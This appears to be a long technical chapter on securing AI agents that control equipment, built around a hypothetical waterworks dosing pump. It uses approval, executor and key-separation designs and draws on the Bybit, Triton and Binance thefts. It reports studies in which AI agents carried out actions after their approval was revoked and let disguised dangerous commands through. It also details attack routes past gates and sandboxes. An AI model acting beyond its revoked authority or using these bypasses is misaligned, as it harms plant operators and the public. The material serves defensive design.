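Even careful approvers can all make the same mistake if they depend on the same screen. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record at the time. The money was in a *cold wallet*, a reserve kept apart from the exchange's daily trading. At least three people had to sign any transfer, each using a key stored in a separate hardware device.

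The signers prepared their transactions on a website run by the wallet's supplier, Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack from the altered code:

1. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe developer and used it to change the website's code. The site worked normally for everyone except Bybit.
2. A Bybit signer began what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.
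3. The altered code saved a copy of that transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware device.
4. The signer approved it. The code then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer on the website.
5. After collecting enough signatures, the attackers submitted the hidden transaction themselves. The wallet's software checked the signatures and found them valid.
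6. The transaction didn't move any money. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied it.

The hardware devices gave the signers a second but unhelpful view of the transaction. Rivas and colleagues can't tell exactly which devices the signers used. Some models would have displayed the real transaction as long strings of digits, and others would have asked for a signature without showing the contents. The clearest warning was a field that read 1 instead of 0, meaning the wallet would run someone else's code. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting a few weeks earlier, so even an attentive signer might have accepted it.

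By the authority cut, an attacker had to compromise three signers to satisfy Bybit's policy. The attackers compromised none, because all the signers relied on evidence from one website. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, Trail of Bits recommends that signers recompute the transaction's hash on a separate computer and compare it with the one on the hardware device. Trail of Bits acknowledges that its account of Bybit's internal practices is partly guesswork, but the advice doesn't depend on that account. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025), in *The Bybit Incident*, also call for checks through several independent channels. Rivas and colleagues write that a service comparing each transaction with a fixed policy might have stopped the theft. A gate that allowed only transfers to known wallets would have refused this one, regardless of what the signers saw on screen.

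In any split with several approvers, each one needs an independent view of what the signature covers. The software that produces this view must work from the exact message the approver is about to sign, and no two approvers should rely on the same software or supplier. The view must also be readable. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, limited to the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, could have shown each transaction in plain words.

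Suppose two engineers at the waterworks must approve a higher maximum dose. The first reads the request on the control-room screen. The second uses a handheld device from another supplier, which decodes the request itself and shows "maximum dose: from 2.0 to 2.5 mg/L". If an attacker has changed the control-room software so that it displays a request for 20 mg/L as 2.5, the second engineer sees the 20 and refuses. If the handheld only displayed a picture sent by the control room, both engineers would see 2.5 and sign.

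## Executing actions and guarding the device

The executor holds the write credential needed to change the pump's dose, so it is the last node that can refuse a bad command. It has to catch commands that differ from what the approver signed, and approvals that were sound when given but no longer are.

### The executor's seven steps

For the change from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L, the executor takes these steps in order.

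| Step | What the executor does | Attack it stops or exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify | Checks the approver's signature with the public key it has stored | A forged approval |
| 2. Match | Hashes the command it is about to send and compares the hash with the approval; compares the pump's current dose with the approved starting dose | A swap: the approver signs 1.4 and the agent submits 3.9 |
| 3. Check validity | Reads its clock and asks whether anyone has revoked the approval or changed the policy | A delay: the attacker holds the approval back until the water no longer needs it |
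| 4. Mark | Saves the nonce as spent | A replay of the same approval |
| 5. Write | Sets the dose with the write credential | A direct command from the agent, which has no credential |
| 6. Read back | Reads the dose from the pump | A command that someone altered or blocked on its way to the pump |
| 7. Record | Sends a signed receipt to the approver's log | A cover-up on the executor, since the approver has its own copy |

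Attackers look for gaps between the steps. For example, if the executor hashes one copy of a command and sends another, the agent may be able to change the second copy after the check. Kodathala and colleagues use a gateway that stores the proposed command, has the approver sign the hash of the stored copy, and executes only that copy.

Step 4 has a similar gap. If an attacker submits the same approval twice at the same instant, and the executor looks up the nonce for both requests before marking the nonce as used, it accepts both. The lookup and the mark therefore have to be indivisible, and the mark has to be on disk so that a crash can't erase it. Jing also has the executor make this record itself, because a separate reporting process could fail and leave the approval usable.

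A crash or a lost reply can leave the executor without confirmation that the pump received the command. *Nexus* (2026), a system through which agents operate computers, browsers and phones, rejects stale and repeated messages but doesn't guarantee that a device action happens only once. At the waterworks, the executor can usually check by reading back the dose. If the pump shows 1.4, the executor records a success. If it shows 1.0, the executor records a failure and the agent has to request a new approval. A command such as "release five litres" leaves no setting to read, so the device has to keep a record of which commands it has carried out.

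Ma and Schmid tested most of these checks with 29 requests to their executor. It refused all 25 attacks, which included altered approvals, changed recipients and replays, and accepted all four legitimate requests. The researchers chose the attacks to match the checks, so the result shows that the checks work, but not that they cover every possible attack. On another benchmark, four prompt injections succeeded against their system. All four used actions that the policy allowed, so an executor can't detect them by comparing a command with its approval.

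### Approvals that lapse before the write

Step 3 is the hardest to get right, because an approval can lapse just after the executor has checked it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, whose makers have since fixed the flaws. In 12 of them, the product executed something the approval had never covered. One product, for example, showed the user a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had approved running it. The advisories confirm that the problem occurs, but 13 of them concern one product, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

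Santos-Grueiro's remedy is *commit-time authorization*. The system must establish that an action is authorised in the same indivisible operation that carries it out. For a command *x*, it needs at least one justification *J*, meaning an approval together with the facts it depends on, that passes five tests:

Authorised(*x*) ⇔ there is a *J* with Live(*J*), Current(*J*), Ready(*J*), Bound(*J*, *x*) and Eligible(*J*)

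At the waterworks, the tests would be as follows:

- *Live*: nobody has revoked the approval.
- *Current*: the pump still doses 1.0 mg/L, the policy is still version 12 and the reading is recent enough.
- *Ready*: any earlier change that the approval relies on has finished.
- *Bound*: the approval names this exact command.
- *Eligible*: nobody has cancelled the task that the command belongs to.

A single justification has to pass all five. Suppose the approver signs approval A under policy version 12. The engineers then issue version 13, and the approver signs approval B for the same command under the new version but later revokes it. If an executor checks separately whether some approval is unrevoked and whether some approval matches the current policy, A passes the first check and B passes the second, although neither approval is valid. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed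 cases, but it is easy to make when different services hold the facts.

Checking again just before a write isn't enough if the approvals and the data are on different machines. In one experiment, a program checked both services before writing, and the researcher had the approval revoked between the check and the write. All 15 writes still went through.

To close this gap, the approval service can turn an approval into a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact command. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation. With reservations, none of the 15 unauthorised writes succeeded, because the approval service did not issue reservations for revoked approvals.

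An existing reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone revokes its approval. If the reservation lasts τ and each machine's clock is within ε of the correct time, the write happens at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. With a two-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that limit is 2.2 seconds, which is harmless for a dose that affects the water over minutes. The pump itself would have to use up the reservation, since any delay between the executor and the pump would otherwise add to that time.

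The extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, but they cause refusals when several agents compete. Of 16 simultaneous requests to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first change had made their approvals out of date. The waterworks' approvals cause the same kind of refusal, because each one includes the starting dose and goes out of date when the dose changes.

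Designers can't rely on the agent to detect that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested each model in 36 runs in which the owner withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, these numbers fell to one and zero, but two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, still completed it in 10 and 15 runs. A model that follows every notice still can't respond to one that arrives after its last check.

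The check at the point of writing also meant that agents could still do permitted work after a refusal. In 12 coding runs with GPT, Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live service. The agents then tried to publish there, and the check refused every time. In 11 of the runs, the agent then published to a test area for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed. In 12 runs of the same kind without the check, the agents published to the live service every time.

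### How much each layer stops

Jing measured how much such layers help on an ordinary Windows computer where an agent runs commands and changes files. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults. Jing compared eight versions of the system, including a series of five in which each version has more protection than the one before.

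| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Attacks on approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | – |
| Gate that reads the command's text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 (7.4%) |
| Full role split | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Role split, with a check of the file's bytes at execution | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) |

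The first column leaves out five disguised commands that Windows couldn't have run. The second covers files changed after approval, forged approvals and replayed approvals. In step 2 of its procedure, the executor checks the file's bytes. Before Jing added this check, two of seven tests that altered an approved file deleted a decoy file. Afterwards, none of the seven ran.

Much of the protection against disguised commands came from the sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that lets the agent's commands write only in its working folder. A gate that reads the text of a command has to recognise every way of referring to a protected file, and Windows offers many, including short names, links and calls from a Python program. The sandbox restricts the write itself, however the command is worded.

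The last version stopped 106 attacks that direct execution let through. The text gate accounts for 64 of these, the move to the full split for 15 and the sandbox for 27. The sandbox stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the full split. A team that copied only the split would still let through almost a third of the disguised attacks.

The sandbox figures in the table come from a model of its behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable test, and five of the 66 (7.6%) took effect. The totals agree closely, but the five commands that the model had predicted were all different ones. One of the five that took effect deleted a decoy file outside the working folder without any warning, because the file was on a different disk volume, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletions. In a separate comparison of 88 commands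 with the sandbox on and off, 45 more ran with it off.

The final version also refused 6 of the 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The text gate had refused none of them. The gate allowed work in the agent's folder and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the agent's folder, so the gate approved some tasks that then failed. Teams that combine two layers should check that the layers' limits match.

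The next table compares this version with the three models that Jing restrained only with a prompt.

| Who decides | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Final version of the system | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

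The models were tested on a smaller sample of cases, so only the large differences mean much. Jing also counted a request for human confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would confirm its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions, and a careful person might have stopped some of the attacks in those cases. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same case agreeing only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

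The benchmark exposed four defects. Two were in the approvals, which covered the agent's stated intent instead of the file and could be used more than once. The third was a programming error that made the gate reject every request of two legitimate kinds. The summary figures didn't reveal this error because the rejections looked like strictness. The fourth was that the log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once.

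The log lost 9.7% of its records with two processes writing and 31.3% with eight. A lock on the file ended the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. At the waterworks, the lost records could include the list of spent nonces or the only evidence of an attack. The log also slowed the system down as it grew. Finding the oldest approval among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, and still took 228 milliseconds after improvements.

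One person designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran the tests on a single computer. Another team might have thought of disguises that Jing didn't, and other operating systems have different weak points. The study's figures are therefore a better guide to how much each layer helps relative to the others than to how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

### If the attacker controls the executor

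An attacker who takes over the executor can skip the first four steps and write to the device. An attacker may also bypass the executor and reach the device directly. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that five US agencies warned in August 2026 of such attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, which run machinery at water utilities, factories and other plants. Protection against either attacker has to come from the device or something directly in front of it.

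One remedy is for the device to verify approvals itself, as the pump controller does in design B. *Agent Authenticator* describes a message that the device could check. The receiving party supplies a random challenge. The message contains that challenge, the action, a counter that always increases, and the hash of a *mandate*, and it is signed with the agent's key. The mandate is a statement, signed by a human approver, that lists what the agent may do, when that permission expires and which actions need fresh approval. For those actions, the approver also signs the hash of the whole message.

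The waterworks could adapt this for its pump. The pump controller sends a random number, and the approver includes it in the signed approval for 1.4 mg/L. The controller accepts the approval only if the signature is valid and the number is the one it sent less than 30 seconds ago. An attacker on the executor can block or delay the approval but can't change 1.4 to 3.9. Because the controller needs only a timer, nobody can make an old approval valid again by changing the controller's clock.

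Many older controllers can't check signatures, so the plant can put a small verifying computer between the network and the pump, give it its own administrator, and leave no other route to the pump. This computer should do nothing else, because whoever controls it has the powers a compromised executor would otherwise have.

A second remedy is to limit the write credential. If it can only set the dose on pump 1, an attacker who controls the executor can't reprogram the controller or touch other pumps. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a system that controls agents' writes to cloud storage, the credential used to write a file is separate from the caller's credential and from the key used to sign approvals. The paper cautions that separate credentials don't prove that a caller can't bypass the gate.

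A credential that expires after a few minutes also makes a stolen copy less useful. It helps much less against an attacker who stays on the executor, because he receives every new credential as it arrives. The plant could use another service that issues a credential only after receiving a valid approval. The attacker would then have to wait for an approval, but he could still use one for a dose of 1.4 to set a dose of 3.9. To prevent that, the credential has to include the exact dose and the pump has to check it, which amounts to the first remedy.

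### A limit on every command

The third remedy is the interlock. The waterworks' cap of 4.0 mg/L allows 3.9 whether or not that level is appropriate, but it works even if an attacker has taken over all the servers.

Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, tested this combination of layers on a simulated controller for a water-pumping line. They sent 2,400 attacking agents against it, instructed to read the first few settings and then write the highest possible value to every setting they could reach. A gate on the network, which used a small AI model for some decisions, checked each request. When it identified an agent as hostile, it sent the agent to a decoy, where its commands had no effect.

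The gate blocked between 99.4% and 100% of the writes to settings that could damage the equipment, depending on how the agents tried to hide. It let through 1,427 other writes, made up of 1,421 that it classified as harmless and six stop commands, which it always allows. The controller's own range check rejected all 1,427, and no agent's write took effect on the protected controller.

This is good evidence for having two layers, but most of the attackers' writes were easy for the range check to catch. About nine in ten contained 65,535, the largest number the setting can hold. An attacker who understood the equipment would choose a harmful value inside the permitted range. The agents also all used the same model, the equipment was synthetic, and the authors work for Tractian, the company behind the system. By the study's count, the controller also rejected the six stop commands. That could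 be dangerous in a real plant, so engineers should test that an interlock still lets operators stop the machine.

How useful an interlock is depends on how tight its limit is. The waterworks' policy allows at most 2.0 mg/L, so a cap of 4.0 lets an attacker reach twice the permitted maximum. A lower cap would reduce the harm but might stop the plant from adding enough chlorine when the water suddenly needs more. The plant can also limit how fast the dose rises or how much chlorine the pump uses in a day. Some limits can be physical, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

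### Triton

An interlock gives this protection only if the attacker can't change it. In 2017, attackers reached a refinery's safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. Threatpost, citing E&E News, identifies the refinery as Petro Rabigh's plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast and dates its shutdowns to the evening of 4 August.

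CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye's account of the attack. The attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They installed Triton, malware made for this type of controller, and tried to reprogram the controllers with it. Some controllers detected a failure, went into a safe state and shut the process down. The owner then began to investigate.

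The U.S. Department of Justice, which later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute, says the malware caused a fault that led to two emergency shutdowns. Prosecutors say the attackers wanted the refinery to run unsafely while appearing normal. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) point out in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers didn't intend the shutdowns. Without the fault, the refinery might have kept running with a safety system that the attackers controlled. Miller and colleagues also found the same attacker at a second industrial site.

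Two barriers should have kept the attackers out. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security firm Dragos that found the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against best practice. The controllers also had a physical key switch, and someone had left it in the "program" position. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, advises customers to isolate the safety network, and to turn the key back and remove it after each change. Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important* adds that engineering workstations shouldn't also connect to any other plant network.

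The key switch is a form of separation of duties. When it is in the right position, a remote attacker needs the help of someone at the cabinet. The waterworks should protect its interlock the same way. Changing the 4.0 cap should require a key at the pump, and the laptop that makes the change should never connect to the executor's network.

### Government guidance on AI in industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary advice from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The document states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models are unreliable and can invent information. At the waterworks, the agent may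 therefore propose a dose but should have no part in the interlock.

CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. A policy gate that approves ordinary dose changes on its own departs from a strict reading of this advice, so a plant that uses one should be able to justify it. For AI that updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should intervene. The waterworks could let the gate approve small changes and require an operator to approve anything above, say, 1.5 mg/L. The operator would then see few enough requests to examine each one.

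Another recommendation is for plants to send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access into the plant. This is straightforward for readings, but approved commands still have to get in. In *Nexus*, the device's own software opens the connection or regularly checks for waiting commands. An executor inside the plant could collect approved commands the same way, so the plant wouldn't need to accept connections from outside. The executor and the pump would still have to check the commands just as carefully, because they would still come from outside.

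CISA also asks plants to define safe operating limits for their devices, log the AI under an identity separate from those of people and machines, and have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It notes that AI may be too slow for some control tasks.

Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises guidance on AI agents that the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published in May 2026. The guidance warns against giving agents more access than a task needs and recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. At the waterworks, the agent could at first only propose doses, which operators would enter by hand.

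US agencies have also issued guides to using "zero trust" in industrial plants. Zero trust means assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network and checking every user, device and message. *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026) lists one guide's priorities as dividing the plant into zones with controlled connections, strengthening access controls and managing suppliers. The guide also describes how old equipment and safety requirements make this difficult. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes similar advice for military and national security systems.

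Small utilities may not be able to follow all of this. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical water utility has one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. Such a utility could start by taking the pump controller off the internet, setting a tight interlock and keeping the key out of the switch, since these measures need little upkeep.

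## Keeping keys and nodes independent

Design B at the waterworks needs two signatures before the pump raises the dose, one from the observer and one from the approver. The second signature adds protection only if an attacker can't get both with one break-in. If both keys are in the same backup file, or one person administers both servers, one break-in is enough.

### A separate key for each job

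Many agents use keys that are easy to steal. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens. In 2025, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for them. Any program on those machines could read the keys, and a copied key works from anywhere.

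The paper's remedy is a separate program, the authenticator, which keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on its behalf. A human approver has a passkey, a login key stored in a phone or security device. The design has four kinds of key:

| Key | Holder | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's passkey device | Approves the agent's mandate and single risky actions | Long |
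| Identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment exists |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, with one key per agent and service | Signs the agent's requests to that service | Until the mandate expires or someone revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
| Evidence key | The same hardware | Signs the record of actions | Replaced at regular intervals |

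The model can't reach any of these keys, and each is useful for only one purpose. A thief with the credential key for a code-hosting service can't use it to log in to a cloud provider. The evidence key is also forward-secure, so a thief who gets today's key can't use it to forge last month's records.

Tong and colleagues apply the same idea in AID-Guard, which signs a permission for each action and also records it in a database. A thief who has only the signing key can forge a permission, but the system refuses it because it has no matching record. Other keys are used to confirm that a request whose reply got lost never took effect. A thief with one of those keys could make the system repeat an action that had already succeeded, but couldn't authorise a new one. These limits no longer hold if an attacker controls the computer that all the parts run on, and the prototype assumes that nobody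 does.

At the waterworks, the approver should sign approvals with one key and log entries with another. If it used the same key for both, an attacker who could get text of their choice into the log might create a signed entry that the executor would accept as an approval. Each signed message should also state its type, such as "reading" or "approval", so that a receiver can reject one type presented as another.

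### Where a key is stored

A secure hardware chip can generate a key pair and never release the private key. Programs can ask the chip to sign something but can't copy the key. *Agent Authenticator* defines four assurance levels, so a service can set a minimum level without understanding every manufacturer's chip.

| Level | Where the key is | What an attacker on the same computer can try |
|---|---|---|
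| AL0 | In ordinary software | Copy the key |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or replaced by a cloud provider's workload identity | Break the operating system's protection, or use the cloud identity |
| AL2 | In a dedicated security chip | Ask the chip to sign |
| AL3 | In a hardware-isolated environment that also protects the agent's code | Break the isolation, or exploit a bug in the protected code |

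For example, a service might require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent can publish software. AL2 is a sensible minimum for the observer and the approver at the waterworks, since someone could use either one's key to harm people.

Moving from AL1 to AL2 stops an attacker from taking the key away, but he can still use it where it is. The authenticator tries to prevent this by signing only for programs it launched itself. According to the paper, this check is weaker on systems that can't reliably show which program started which. The paper's threat model also excludes attackers with administrator rights, and nobody has yet built a full implementation. The waterworks has to assume that whoever controls the approver's server can sign with its key until someone removes him.

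### Enrolling and replacing keys

The pump controller trusts whatever public keys somebody has installed on it, so enrolment needs as much protection as the keys. *Agent Authenticator* registers a new agent key with a service as follows:

1. The service sends a fresh random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair in its secure hardware. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of how the hardware protects the key, which includes the random number.
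3. The authenticator shows the human approver a draft of the agent's mandate in plain language, and the approver signs it with a passkey.
4. The service checks the attestation and the approver's signature, then stores the public key. It can later revoke this key without affecting the person's own account.

The agent never approves its own key. The waterworks can apply the same rule to its staff by not letting the people who run a node enroll that node's key. If the IT administrator runs the approver's server, for example, a control engineer reads the hash of the new public key from that server's own screen and installs the key at the pump cabinet with the physical key switch turned. An instrument technician installs the observer's key the same way. The pump controller lets each of them change the key for only one role.

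The engineer can then install a false approver key but not a false observer key, so he can no longer supply both signatures himself. He could still pair a false approval with a genuine low reading, unless the pump controller enforces the policy's dose limits or every key replacement needs a second person.

For routine replacements, the old key can conveniently sign for the new one. After a suspected theft, the plant should ignore the old key, because a thief who has it could use it to enrol his own key and lock the plant out. The plant should instead enrol a new key in person and have the pump reject every approval that the old key signed.

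A key that can't leave its chip can't be backed up, so someone has to enrol a new key if the server breaks. People sometimes make copies of keys to avoid this work. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* describes a cryptocurrency project that had accidentally backed up seven private keys to one developer's computer. They included three owner keys for each of two shared wallets on different blockchains. An attacker used malware on that computer to take control of the project's systems on both blockchains, even though each wallet nominally had several owners.

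### Splitting one key into shares

Some keys must be recoverable after a machine is lost, even though no other machine holds the whole key. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how the owner can do this by splitting the key into shares. Any sufficiently large group of shares can restore the key, while a smaller group reveals nothing about it.

The method uses a straight line to split a secret into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share is not enough because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

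A small example shows the arithmetic. All calculations are modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. The secret is 7, and the owner picks a random slope, here 5:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 13)

- Node 1 gets *f*(1) = 12.
- Node 2 gets *f*(2) = 17, which leaves 4.
- Node 3 gets *f*(3) = 22, which leaves 9.

Nodes 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 12 − 4 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13. The other pairs can do the same with different multipliers.

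Node 1's share shows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on for all 13 possible secrets. The owner picked the slope at random, so each secret is as likely as before. Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 13, but the reasoning is the same.

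Shamir's method protects a key in storage. But to sign, a machine has to collect two shares and reassemble the key, and an attacker on that machine can copy it.

### Signing without restoring the key

Threshold signing removes this weak moment. Each node uses its own share to calculate part of a signature, and only the parts leave the nodes. In *FROST* (2020), Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg describe a version for Schnorr signatures, a common type whose arithmetic makes this easy. To sign a message with an ordinary Schnorr key *s*, the signer picks a one-time secret number *r*, calculates a number *c* from a hash that covers the message, and publishes:

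*z* = *r* + *cs*

Continuing the example, nodes 1 and 2 sign together as follows:

1. Node 1 picks the one-time number 4 and node 2 picks 6. Each sends the other a *commitment*, a value that fixes its number without revealing it.
2. Both calculate *c* from the message, the commitments and the public key. Suppose *c* is 3.
3. Node 1 multiplies its share by 2, as in the restoration above, and calculates 4 + 3 × 2 × 12 = 76, which leaves 11.
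4. Node 2 multiplies its share by −1 and calculates 6 − 3 × 4 = −6, which is the same as 7 modulo 13.
5. Anyone can add the two results: 11 + 7 = 18, which leaves 5.

A signer with the whole key, 7, and the combined one-time number, 10, would have got 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which also leaves a remainder of 5. The two nodes have therefore produced the same signature without either learning the key.

The real protocol gives each node two one-time numbers and ties them to the message and the group of signers. Without this step, an attacker could forge a signature by combining results from many simultaneous signing sessions. Nodes must also never reuse a one-time number, because two signatures made with the same number can reveal a node's share of the key. Komlo and Goldberg also have the nodes generate their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists, even at the start.

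The result is a single normal signature, so a pump controller that can check only one signature needs no new software. But the signature doesn't show which nodes took part, so the nodes have to log that separately. Sharing one key also can't enforce different roles. If the observer and two approvers held equal shares, the two approvers could sign without the observer. The waterworks should therefore keep separate observer and approver keys, and could then split the approver key among several nodes.

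Threshold signing makes stealing a key much harder, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the service that requests signatures. Suppose three approver nodes share a key, any two can sign, and a coordinating server sends them commands. If the nodes sign whatever the coordinator forwards, an attacker who takes over the coordinator can have any command signed without ever seeing a key share. Each node must check the command against the policy and signed readings that it received by its own route, so that an attacker has to compromise two nodes.

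### The Binance theft

This difference can cost an exchange billions of dollars. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, mostly from *hot wallets*, which an exchange keeps online to pay customers' withdrawals. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), Binance used multiparty computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signing, to divide control of the wallets' keys between several parties. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the theft, says the company had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

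Binance described the attackers' route in a fuller report on 3 November. Mynavi News and The Block summarise it:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs the wallets searched the web for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed its credentials. By then the attackers knew what the engineer worked on and who the engineer's colleagues were.
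2. In September, attackers posing as recruiters interviewed another engineer by video. They asked for a programming exercise, which the engineer downloaded to a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't recognise.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two more engineers, who worked on the wallets.
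4. On one of these they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on the company's servers.
5. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script in it. This gave them access to the internal service that signs for the wallets, and they sent out money without going through the normal withdrawal process.

The blockchain records support this account. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* finds that the money left through ten blockchains and that the evidence points to the system that signs for the hot wallets. Live Trading News' *Binance* quotes TRM's observation that wallets with different types of key all "produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour". Control of one signing system is a simpler explanation for this than the theft of many different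 keys. TRM reached this conclusion before Binance published the full route, so their agreement is more convincing.

Binance's many keys were therefore less independent than one might expect. An attacker who could request a signature from one wallet could do the same with the others. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* reports TRM's advice to separate signing systems and approval paths by blockchain and wallet type, so that one break-in can't reach them all.

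The signature that led to the largest loss did not authorise a specific payment. Since 2025, an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign a *delegation* that lets a program act for it. The signature covers the blockchain, the program's address and the wallet's transaction counter, but not an amount or recipient. Binance's wallet was so busy that the attackers couldn't predict its counter, so they obtained delegations for 50 consecutive values, one of which matched. Less than four minutes later, their program took about $2.5 billion in a single transaction.

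The delegation also stayed in force. Binance stopped withdrawals, but that didn't cancel a permission recorded on the blockchain, and new customer deposits kept arriving in the wallet. The Business Times' *Binance hackers weaponised feature that makes crypto wallets easier to use* puts the total taken through this permission at roughly $3.6 billion. Binance cancelled the permission almost four hours after the attackers put it in place. The split key contributed to the delay, because no single party could immediately sign the cancellation. TRM recommends preparing and testing such a cancellation in advance. The waterworks could also prepare and test how it would revoke an approver's key.

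According to Mynavi News, Binance hasn't said which function of the AI tool the attackers abused. Accounts of Binance's report also leave open which rules the signing service applied to a request, whether the parties with key shares checked requests separately, and why 50 delegations in a row didn't trigger a refusal. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company as saying that some of its security measures will remain private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the attackers defeated several checks or found a path that had none. In either case, a gate at each key-share holder that signed only transfers matching a customer's withdrawal request would have refused the delegations.

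### How shared failures change the odds

At Binance, one deployment permission exposed wallets on ten blockchains. Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several supposedly independent parts. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, estimates the effect of such events by assuming that a share β of each part's failures affects all the parts together and that the rest occur independently.

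Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given node within a year. The chance that two nodes both fall is then:

*P* = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the shared event, and the second is two separate break-ins. Suppose *p* is 1%. If the nodes are fully independent, β is 0 and the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If 10% of compromises are shared, it is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11%

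That is almost eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. The next table adds a third node, so the attacker needs all three.

| Share of compromises that are common (β) | Two nodes both fall | Three nodes all fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

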